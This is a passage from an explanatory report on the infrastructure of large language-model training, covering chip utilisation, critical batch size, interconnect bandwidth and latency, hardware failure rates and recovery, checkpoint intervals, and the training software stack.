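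Average utilisation over the whole run was lower than in the test. Training on roughly 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 73 days on 1,536 chips, that is about 200 trillion operations a second per chip, or 21% of the 16-bit peak. SK Telecom had planned for 384 trillion per chip on 1,024 chips and added another 512 when the speed fell short. It attributes the difficulty of sharing experts more widely mainly to its cloud network, and says other set-ups may do better.

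### Why more chips stop helping

If the batch stays the same size, adding chips leaves fewer texts for each. In a layout without tensor or context parallelism, and with one text per microbatch, the number of microbatches per pipeline stage (m ÷ p) equals the number of texts per chip. For A.X K1, this number was 12. Sarkar and colleagues found that speed levels off when the ratio is at least four and collapses as the ratio falls towards one.

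DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens is about 15,400 texts of 4,096 tokens, so the ratio would fall to four at about 3,800 chips. Using more chips efficiently would require tensor or context parallelism, or a better pipeline schedule. The threshold is only a guide, because Sarkar and colleagues derived it from models with up to 18 billion active parameters on eight-chip nodes.

Dividing the model more finely also makes each chip less efficient. Chips run fastest on large matrices, but tensor parallelism cuts matrices into thinner pieces, and many recent models have small experts to begin with. According to NVIDIA, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama-405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. When operations are very small, the server's main processor may not issue instructions fast enough to keep the chip busy. In *Piper*, Dash and Wang expanded a model from 16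 experts on 64 GPUs to 256 experts on 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU in the larger run was 73% as fast as those in the smaller run.

A larger batch gives every chip more to do, but it eventually teaches the model little more per update. A gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text. Once the sample is large enough for a good estimate, adding more text barely changes the direction of the update. The critical batch size marks where this begins to matter. In *Power Lines* (2025), the definition comes from a curve that relates batch size B to the tokens and updates needed to reach a given loss:

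tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B_crit)

updates = minimum updates × (1 + B_crit/B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. At four times that size, it needs five times the minimum tokens and 1.25 times the minimum updates. The larger batch would take four times as many chips and 2.5 times as much arithmetic, but the run would be only 1.6 times as fast. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines the critical size more strictly, as the largest batch at which doubling the size still roughly halves the number of updates. By either definition, the largest batch the hardware can handle may be a poor choice, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) notes.

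The critical batch size changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. When training started with small batches and enlarged them, the smaller model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates. SK Telecom also enlarged the batch while training A.X K1, from 2,048 texts to 16,384 over the first 295 billion tokens.

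Longer runs can use larger batches. *Power Lines* quotes a fit from a 302-million-parameter model:

B_crit = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives a batch size of about 35 million tokens. DeepSeek used 63 million. Extrapolating that far from a small model is risky, but the result suggests that DeepSeek had little room to speed up training by enlarging the batch. A small run has less room to enlarge the batch in absolute terms. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did about equally well with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, the largest tested.

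Most measurements of how well training scales do not show this limit. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300 chips at 13 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Each chip ran at 98% of the per-chip speed reached with 4,096 chips. But this kind of test increases the batch along with the number of chips, so it measures how fast the cluster processes tokens, not how much the model learns from each one.

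### Designing a model for a particular cluster

Developers often choose the model design that reaches the lowest loss for a given number of FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, this favours many experts, with few used per token. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon found that loss kept falling as they reduced the share of parameters used per token, across the whole range they tested. Making each expert smaller also lowered loss.

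Those designs also run more slowly. The researchers modelled training speed on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips and predicted that the design that used the smallest share of its parameters would take 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the one that used the largest. The design with the smallest experts would take 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest. In their measurements, utilisation for the same model also varied by a factor of up to 3.1 between layouts.

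The researchers then searched for the best model that 256 B200s could train in 20 days. The model they predicted would do best uses 14.5 billion of its roughly 330 billion parameters per token, and its training run performs 1.23 × 10²³ FLOP at only 12.4% utilisation. Another design would perform 1.94 × 10²³ FLOP in the same 20 days but end with a higher loss. The best design for the cluster therefore differed from both the one with the lowest loss per FLOP and the one that kept the chips busiest. The exact figures are uncertain because the best model's training run is about 150 times larger than any the researchers used to fit their loss predictions.

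The researchers also trained four models to check their predictions, and the predictions ranked the models' utilisation correctly. For much of the training, a model with 126 billion parameters had a lower loss than one with 250 billion after the same number of FLOPs. The larger model had higher utilisation, so it did about 1.2 times as much computation in the same chip time. When the researchers compared the two by chip time, the larger model reached the lower loss much earlier. The difference at equal FLOPs was small by the end, so the experiment supports the general argument better than it supports any particular design.

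## The connections between chips

The number of chips that can usefully share a training run depends on how quickly they can pass data to one another. Data centres have very fast links within a node or rack and slower links between nodes or racks. Consumer computers have much slower links at every level.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before any of it arrives. For a single transfer:

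time = latency + data ÷ bandwidth

Network makers usually give bandwidth in bits per second, and chip makers usually give it in bytes per second. A byte is eight bits, so a 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 gigabytes (GB) a second.

Bandwidth largely determines how long big transfers take, and latency how long small ones take. Latency matters more in collective operations, because they consist of many steps. In one common method, the chips form a ring and pass pieces of the data to their neighbours. An all-reduce among p chips then takes 2 × (p − 1) steps, as Avesani, Gu and colleagues explain in *The Life of a Token* (2026). Arranging the chips as a branching tree takes about 2 × log₂ p steps. For 1,024 chips, that is 2,046 steps in a ring or 20 in a tree. If each step adds a delay of 9 microseconds, the total delay is about 18 milliseconds in the ring and 0.2 milliseconds in the tree.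 The ring is still usually better for large transfers because it keeps every link busy.

*Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports how message size affected bandwidth on a cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Collective operations, which exchange data among a group of chips, needed messages of about 256 megabytes to reach full bandwidth, while a transfer between two chips needed only about 2 megabytes.

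### Inside a node and a rack

NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. Switch chips let every GPU in a group send data to any other at full NVLink speed. Nvidia advertises 900 GB a second for each H100, which is 450 GB a second in each direction.

The table compares how fast one chip can send data across three generations. The H100's network speed comes from the cluster that Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used in *Breaking Routing and Inter-Device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts*. The speeds for the two newer systems come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

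| System | Chips joined by NVLink | NVLink, per chip | Network between groups, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 node | 8 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

In all three, NVLink is nine times as fast as the network. The number of chips that NVLink joins changes more. If 64 chips share a model's experts, they occupy eight H100 nodes, and most of their traffic has to use the slower network. In a 72-chip rack, all of that traffic can use NVLink.

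Google instead arranges its TPU 8t training chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip has direct links to six neighbours. A pod contains up to 9,600 of these chips, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Data for a more distant chip must hop through the ones in between. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around the grid in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away.

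This suits exchanges between neighbours but slows the exchange of tokens among experts, in which any chip may need to reach any other. For the TPU 8i, which is mainly for running models, Google chose a layout with at most seven hops between any two chips. Gupta and Mugazambi say this cuts latency by up to half for work that involves a lot of communication.

### Between nodes

On an ordinary network, the operating system uses the main processor to copy outgoing data several times. At hundreds of gigabits a second, this becomes a bottleneck. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids it by letting a network card transfer data straight from one machine's memory to another's. Nvidia's GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory, and Google's TPU 8t has an equivalent.

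Two kinds of network commonly provide RDMA. InfiniBand has its own cards, cables and switches. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) uses Ethernet hardware, and its second version wraps the data in standard internet packets so that routers can forward it. Avesani and colleagues put the overhead of either at a few percent for large messages under good conditions. Clusters usually carry this traffic on a separate network from the one used to load training data and save checkpoints.

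Because one switch cannot connect thousands of chips, engineers arrange switches in layers. In the ByteDance cluster, which has more than 2,000 eight-chip nodes, the lowest layer joins the nodes in a rack. A second layer joins racks into groups called minipods, and a third joins the minipods. Data travelling between minipods passes through the most switches.

A network is non-blocking if it has enough capacity for all the chips to communicate at full speed at once. Google's Virgo network does this with two layers of switches that have more ports than usual. It links 134,000 TPU 8t chips and can carry 47 million gigabits a second between the two halves of the system, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026).

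Congestion is hard to avoid because chips in a training run tend to send data at the same moment. Siman-Tov and Singh describe bursts that last less than a millisecond but use a link's full capacity. These bursts strain the switches' buffers, where data waits for a free link. Any delay spreads, because one slow node can hold up every chip that needs its results.

### Where a job sits in the cluster

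A job's speed also depends on where its chips are located. He and colleagues report that ByteDance's production runs spend 30% to 50% of their time on communication, but over 99% of GPU pairs never exchange data directly. A scheduler can therefore speed up a job by placing chips that exchange data near each other.

Spreading a group across more minipods cut bandwidth by up to 17% for collective operations and up to 70% for transfers between two chips. The effect on the speed of a whole run was much smaller. On 96 GPUs, keeping neighbouring pipeline stages in the same minipod raised training speed by an average of 2.3% for an ordinary model and 1.8% for a mixture-of-experts model. Rearranging nodes within one minipod changed speed by at most 0.3%.

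ByteDance's improved scheduler increased speed by 5.7% on 208 GPUs and by 10.6% on more than 9,600, compared with its previous system. The larger gain saves about three days in a month-long run. Poor placement wastes some of a cluster's capacity, but slow links throughout the cluster are a much bigger problem.

### Commodity links

Nvidia stopped putting NVLink on its gaming cards after the RTX 3090, so newer cards exchange data over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a computer. A full-width PCIe 6.0 slot carries up to 128 GB a second each way. The RTX 5090 uses PCIe 5.0, which has half that bandwidth, or about one-seventh that of an H100's NVLink. Real speeds are lower because PCIe has overhead, which Avesani and colleagues put at 5% to 10% for large transfers, and because GPUs may share the path with the processor, disks and network card.

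The gap is wider between computers. A 10-gigabit office network carries 1.25 GB a second, one-fortieth as much as a 400-gigabit link in a cluster. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second is more than 6,000 times slower than the cluster link.

Internet connections also have much higher latency. Data often takes 20 milliseconds or more to travel between homes in different cities, over 2,000 times as long as the 9 microseconds used above. Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips, would be impractical with such delays even if bandwidth were unlimited. Training Llama-405B this way requires 504 exchanges per microbatch, so the delays would total at least ten seconds per microbatch.

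### A gradient exchange at different speeds

Suppose several replicas of a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, average their gradients for every update. In an all-reduce, each replica sends nearly two numbers per parameter. With 32-bit numbers, that comes to:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits

This is 5.4 terabytes. The table shows how long one exchange would take over different connections, and the total for the 235,000 updates in DeepSeek-V3's training run.

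| Connection for each replica | Speed each way | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 chips, each with a 400 Gb/s link | 12,800 GB/s | 0.4 seconds | 27 hours |
| NVLink on one Rubin chip | 1,800 GB/s | 3 seconds | 8 days |
| NVLink on one H100 | 450 GB/s | 12 seconds | 32 days |
| One PCIe slot for an RTX 5090 | 64 GB/s | 84 seconds | 228 days |
| One 400 Gb/s link | 50 GB/s | 107 seconds | 292 days |
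| 10 Gb/s Ethernet | 1.25 GB/s | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| Home broadband at 60 Mb/s | 0.0075 GB/s | 8 days | about 5,000 years |

The last figure is Epoch AI's estimate for training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections in this way. Epoch AI also calculates that keeping each exchange under ten minutes at that speed would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

DeepSeek's actual run made an update about every 20 seconds. With one 400-gigabit link per replica, the chips would have been idle most of the time. Dividing each replica among 256 chips avoids this because each chip sends only its own share of the gradient, about 21 GB, over its own link. Adding a node to a large cluster therefore increases both its bandwidth and its arithmetic speed.

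The times in the example would halve if chips sent 16-bit gradients, and chips can also save time by sending some gradients while still calculating others. Latency, overhead and congestion, which the example leaves out, would lengthen the times. The slower rows assume that every replica exchanges its full gradient at every update, which methods for training across slow connections avoid.

For a mixture-of-experts model inside a cluster, total traffic is much higher than in the example. In SK Telecom's layout for A.X K1, each chip sent about 40 times as much data to and from experts as in gradients. The single-connection rows are hypothetical, since no gaming card or home computer could hold a full replica in its GPU memory.

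### Measured effects on training

NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic on H100s and on GB200s, which come in an earlier rack-scale system that also joins 72 chips by NVLink. In a cluster of 256, each GB200 did 1,048 trillion useful operations a second, or 2.8 times the 368 trillion that each H100 did in a cluster of 1,024. For Qwen3-235B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, the ratio was 2.3 with 16-bit arithmetic and 256 chips of each type.

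These ratios combine the effects of faster chips, larger memory and faster links. NVIDIA's timings of expert exchanges show the effect of the links alone. With NVIDIA's best communication code, GB200s completed these exchanges 1.7 times as fast as H100s among eight chips, where both systems use NVLink, and 6.9 times as fast among 64 chips.

Before tuning, exchanging data between experts took about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time on GB200s, compared with about 40–60% on H100s. Overlapping these exchanges with computation hid nearly all of the delay on the H100s, so most of the remaining 2.8-fold performance gap between the two systems probably comes from the chips and their memory.

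Slow links still cause indirect problems. H100s have less memory than GB200s and needed some of it to overlap communication with computation, so NVIDIA had to recompute more intermediate results on them and use eight pipeline stages instead of four. On the GB200s, the server's processor became the main bottleneck.

Zarka and colleagues found a similar divide when running a model, which leaves less independent work to overlap with communication than training does. They used nodes with four H100s each and a model designed to send tokens to experts while doing other calculations. When the model processed a prompt within one node, 93% of the time spent sending tokens to experts overlapped with other calculations, compared with only 31% across two nodes.

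### Limits for the largest runs

Even data-centre links restrict how large an efficient run can be. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated two limits for three-month runs. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data would take longer than the arithmetic, so utilisation would fall. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency would prevent the run from finishing in time, however many chips it used.

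The first limit is that chips spend more of their time waiting for data, both from their own memory and from other chips, as each chip's piece of the work shrinks. The pieces shrink because finishing a larger run in the same time takes more chips. Multiplying two d-by-d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four.

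The latency limit depends on the number of updates. Epoch AI assumes that a developer trains a model with N parameters on 20N tokens. With a batch of B tokens, the run needs 20N ÷ B updates. Each update requires at least four exchanges per layer. The total delay has to fit within the training time:

(20 × N ÷ B) × 4 × layers × latency ≤ training time

Epoch AI assumes a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The largest model that could be trained in three months would then have about 400 trillion parameters and require 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would make 2 billion updates, at about 4 milliseconds each.

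GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, is about a factor of 20 below the first limit. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach it in under two years. Hardware has changed since the estimate, but not always in ways that raise the limit. Epoch AI found that the limit was lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because arithmetic speed had risen faster than memory and link speeds. Arithmetic speed also rose faster between Nvidia's last two generations. According to StorageReview, Rubin chips do 4-bit training arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as their predecessors, while memory bandwidth rose 2.75-fold and link speeds only doubled. Racks that join 72 chips by NVLink help raise the limit by keeping more traffic on fast links.

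Latency has improved more slowly than any other major measure of hardware performance since 2017, according to Epoch AI. Siman-Tov and Singh report that Google's new network has 40% lower latency than the previous one when it is not busy. By Epoch AI's formula, that reduction would allow a model 1.7 times as large. Since the number of training tokens grows with the model, the limit on training FLOP would rise 2.8-fold. By the same reasoning, a nine-month run could use nine times as much computation as a three-month one.

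Larger batches could raise both limits further, because they reduce the number of updates and give each chip more work between exchanges. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens was 16 times the size in Epoch AI's example. In the formula, this increase alone would raise the latency limit about 250-fold, although Epoch AI's full model already allows for some growth in batch size. Epoch AI calculates that utilisation would start to fall at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, instead of 2 × 10²⁸, if useful batch sizes grow with the amount of data as quickly as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024.

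The 2 × 10²⁸ figure is therefore better read as a warning about efficiency than as a hard limit. It also applies to models that use all their parameters for every token, so it leaves out the expert traffic that takes up so much time in mixture-of-experts runs. Neither figure matters for retraining a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, because DeepSeek-V3's training run was about 6,000 times smaller than the lower figure.

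## Failures during long runs

A run that lasts for weeks has to survive faults in chips, memory, cables and software. Most large runs are synchronous, meaning all the chips finish one update before any starts the next. When one chip stops, the others wait for it the next time they need to exchange data. Standard communication software also fixes the list of participating chips at the start, so it cannot simply drop the missing one. Operators therefore usually stop the whole job, replace the faulty server and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's complete state.

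### How often runs fail

If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to their number:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures for one chip ÷ number of chips

*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the average time between failures for most commodity GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. At 90,000 hours, a single GPU would fail about once every ten years, but a cluster of 30,000 would have a failure about every three hours.

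Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, and found that the rule held for jobs on more than 32 GPUs. The clusters had the same design, but one had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the other had 2.3. The first cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over a year, as driver bugs and bad network links came and went.

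Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s. That is about one every three hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, roughly twice as many. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 2.6 hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. GPU memory accounted for 23%, and faulty arithmetic units, once the leading cause, for only 7%. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time that advances the model, was still 95–97%.

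*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for a system called ByteRobust, with up to 97% effective training time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents during that job. Twenty were planned changes to code or data, and the other 155 occurred about once every 14 hours.

Lablup, a South Korean software company, studied a cluster closer to what a smaller developer might use. The cluster had 63 servers, 60 for training and three as spares, each with eight B200 chips. Upstage, an AI developer, used it to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, and NVIDIA and the storage company VAST Data helped operate the cluster. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, an average of one every 56 hours.

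The table puts these figures on a common scale.

| Source | Chips | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup, quoting Meta on Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 | 51,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 83,000 |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 1.4 | 134,000 |
| Lablup, on Solar Open | 480 | 7.1 | 27,000 |

The sources count interruptions differently, and Lablup's count includes some runs that operators stopped deliberately. At these rates, DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training would be interrupted 20 to 100 times.

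Estimates for much larger clusters also vary. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but scaling up their measured rate gives one every 50 minutes. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Llama 3 rate to project one every 30 minutes on 96,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first network link failure in under half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

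### Recovering from a failure

Some faults produce an error message within seconds, but others leave the job hanging, and the communication software may wait ten minutes before timing out. ByteRobust avoids much of this delay by checking network equipment every 30 seconds and GPUs every 10 seconds.

Operators then have to find the faulty server, which is difficult because all the healthy chips have stopped too. Meta's software records which chips have joined each collective operation and works back to the one holding up the rest. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused on purpose. ByteDance accepts less precision to save time. It may remove a group of eight servers when only one or two are faulty, because leaving a bad server in place can cause repeated crashes.

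Replacing the server can take several minutes if the operator has to request a new allocation for the whole job. Standby servers that have already passed their checks and loaded the software avoid most of this wait. ByteDance keeps enough of them to cover 99% of expected cases, which came to four for a job on 1,024 servers.

The chips must also reconnect to each other. At Meta, this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even after engineers had worked to speed it up. Each chip then loads its part of the checkpoint. On the Solar Open cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. The first update after a restart is also slow because the software has to compile code and prepare data again. At Meta, it could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal update.

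Better software can shorten recovery after a failure. Zhao and colleagues cut recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29 seconds on 128 GPUs connected by a commodity network. Their system keeps a copy of each server's state in a neighbouring server's memory and loads the model while connections are still forming.

Many failures don't require new hardware. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) note in *Leto* that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and could resolve 73% according to a 256-GPU study. Their system keeps the model's state in memory when a training process crashes and has a second process ready to take over. On up to 72 A100s, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems they tested.

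### How often to save

A restart also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which is half the interval between checkpoints on average. Saving more often reduces this loss but interrupts training more. The share of time lost to both is roughly

save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young formula:

best interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)

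On the Solar Open cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and the time between failures was 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The best interval was therefore

√(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes

The team would have lost about 1.3% of training time by saving that often. For most of the run, it saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2%.

The time each save takes matters more on a larger cluster. With a failure every three hours and 18-second saves, the best interval between saves is about 10 minutes, and the overhead from saving and repeating lost work is 5.8%. If each save took five minutes, a typical figure on the Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the best interval would be 42 minutes and the overhead about 24%. Neither overhead figure includes restart time.

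These figures apply when training pauses during each save. ByteRobust instead copies each server's state into main memory, both on that server and on others, while the network would otherwise be idle. This allowed ByteDance to save after every update while slowing training by less than 1%.

### Faults that do not stop the run

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without an error message. Because replicas average their gradients, one bad gradient affects all of them. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

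In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a defective chip harms training. They simulated faults in the H100's circuits, then reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs on 16 H100s. Depending on the number format and model, 57% to 76% of runs ended with prediction quality within 1% of normal. Errors that affected no more than 1% of updates did no measurable harm. But in some runs, the loss looked normal while the parameters drifted away from those of a fault-free run, and the finished models did worse on two language tests.

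The number format affected how visible the damage was. With 8-bit numbers, 42% of runs of the smaller model crashed and only 0.5% finished with noticeably changed quality. With one 16-bit format, 17% crashed and 11% finished with changed quality. A crash wastes time but reveals the fault. The models had only 124 million and 355 million parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to large runs.

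Finding the defective chip is hard because the fault may appear only with certain data or at certain temperatures. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught 70% of cases. When other checks don't find the fault, ByteDance arranges the servers in a grid and replays a shortened version of the job on each row, then on each column. The faulty server is where the failing row and column cross.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flag suspicious updates and recompute the latest training step, which worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. An alarm based only on the size of an error could miss serious cases. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

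Slow hardware also delays the other chips without stopping the run. Lablup cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, delaying completion by 35% on average. Another study it cites found that such delays wasted 10% of GPU time, but mostly because of uneven workloads rather than slow hardware. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, long enough to affect hundreds of updates.

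Three of the 63 servers in the Solar Open cluster accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs, often because operators suspected them of being slow. The cluster did not record the speed of individual updates, so operators noticed slow servers only by comparing whole sessions.

### Keeping the rest of the cluster running

When a chip fails, Meta's new design takes only the affected replica offline, and the other replicas continue with a smaller batch. The recovering replica copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the next exchange. After that update, it has the same parameters as the others and can resume training.

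Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas across four data-centre buildings. They assume a failure every 18 minutes and a full recovery time of 10 minutes. If the whole cluster stops for each recovery, effective training time is 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. With the new design, everything stops for three minutes, and 11 of the 12 replicas work for the other seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

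The three-minute figure assumes two software fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. The stalls in the test added up to nearly five minutes, which would give 72%. The benefit also depends on the failure rate, which is uncertain. With one failure every 50 minutes, ordinary recovery would achieve 80%, and the new design would raise that to 93%.

Training with a missing replica does not seem to harm the model. In tests on 256 GPUs with 500 billion tokens, Meta found no lasting difference in quality, even when it removed three replicas at once for thousands of updates.

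This approach works best with many replicas. The Solar Open run had six, each spread over ten servers, so losing one server would have taken a sixth of the cluster offline. Smaller replicas would reduce that loss, but each chip would have to hold a larger share of the model. Low-communication methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo also let the remaining replicas continue training when one fails.

Lee and colleagues propose giving each group of chips a list of backup work, so that the remaining groups can do a failed group's work. This increases computation two- to threefold, so it makes sense only when restarts would waste even more. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, the method reduced training time by 40% to 50% compared with ordinary replication.

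### Rented and mixed hardware

A smaller cluster fails less often, but its operator may take longer to repair it. At the Solar Open rate, a 2,048-chip cluster would have an interruption every 13 hours. With 30-second saves and a 31-minute reload, it would lose about 7% of its time to failures. But when the Solar Open operators restarted training by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours, and some failures at night or on weekends took much longer. At 3.3 hours per failure, the same cluster would lose more than 20% of its time.

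Automatic restarts help with temporary faults, but on the Solar Open cluster they restored training in only four of 12 cases. The median downtime in those four was 1.9 hours. Most of the other cases involved software or network problems that restarting could not fix. In one case, the job failed 30 times in a row.

The operator also needs spare servers, because a job laid out for 60 servers cannot start on 59. Other jobs often occupied the Solar Open cluster's three spares. Once, replacement hardware lacked a software licence, and restarts failed for hours because too few servers were available. Arcee also had hardware faults on its B300s. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many repairs requiring the vendor. If that rate applies to servers, a cluster of 256 would lose 5 to 13 a month. A renter therefore depends on how quickly the provider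 replaces failed servers.

Storage also has to be fast. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 would be about 8 terabytes. Writing it would take just over three minutes at the Solar Open cluster's average of 40 GB a second, but 1.8 hours over a single 10-gigabit connection.

Small tests may not reveal storage problems. Loading data for the full Solar Open job initially took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem. The 60 servers sent so many small requests that they overwhelmed the storage system. The partners found the cause only after combining measurements from the training software, scheduler, network and storage, and then cut the loading time to under eight minutes. A renter who can see only its own servers would find this much harder to diagnose.

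When a training run mixes types of chip, the slower ones slow the whole run throughout unless the software gives them less work. Mixing chips also complicates checks for silent corruption, because different types can round the same calculation differently even when both are working correctly.

Cloud companies also rent out spare capacity at a discount on the condition that they can take it back. For a synchronous run, losing a server this way has the same effect as a failure. If a provider reclaimed each of 256 servers once a week on average, the run would lose one every 39 minutes. With a 31-minute reload, it would train for eight minutes before the next interruption.

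Researchers have designed systems for these conditions. Bamboo has chips duplicate some of each other's work, and Parcae rearranges the job before the provider reclaims servers. Wan and colleagues say that such systems support only some of the ways of dividing a model among chips. A provider may also reclaim many servers at once, and a small reserve like ByteDance's relies on failures being mostly independent.

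## The software that training depends on

A training run depends on layers of software called the training stack. Anyone can download most of them for free, but fitting them to a particular chip, network and model takes skilled work, which largely determines how much of the hardware's speed the run can use.

### From the chip to the cluster

Drivers are the lowest layer of this software and let the operating system control the accelerators. The next layer is kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Communication libraries move data between chips. Compilers turn researchers' code into kernels and often merge several operations into one, so that the chip reads and writes its memory less.

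Researchers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch or Google's JAX, which computes gradients automatically. For large runs, they add software that divides the model among chips, overlaps communication with arithmetic and saves checkpoints. Nvidia's Megatron Core and the PyTorch developers' TorchTitan do this for PyTorch models. With JAX, a compiler called XLA does much of this work.

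A job scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns servers to each job. A data pipeline filters text, removes duplicates, converts the rest to tokens and delivers them fast enough to keep the chips busy.

The lower layers of the software differ for each make of chip. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, is the oldest and most widely used, and Nvidia's rivals have built equivalents.

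| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming platform | CUDA | ROCm | CANN |
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt, rocBLAS | CANN's operator library |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL |
| Large-scale training | Megatron Core | Adapted versions of Megatron | MindSpeed |

*AsyncHZP* (2025), a paper on training software, attributes GPUs' dominance in language-model training largely to mature software and active developer communities. Google, the best-known exception, trained Gemini on its own TPUs.

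### Open and private parts

PyTorch, JAX, TorchTitan and Megatron Core are open source. CUDA is free, but Nvidia keeps the source code of some important parts private, including cuBLAS. Nvidia used Megatron Core to reach 1,233 trillion useful operations per second on each GB300 chip with DeepSeek-V3, and it publishes the settings for its benchmarks.

Developers often keep their modifications to training software private. Zyphra, an American AI company, trained its ZAYA1 model with an internal version of Megatron (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*). Developers are even more secretive about training data. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most leading developers of models that handle both images and text describe their data only in general terms and treat the exact mixture as proprietary.

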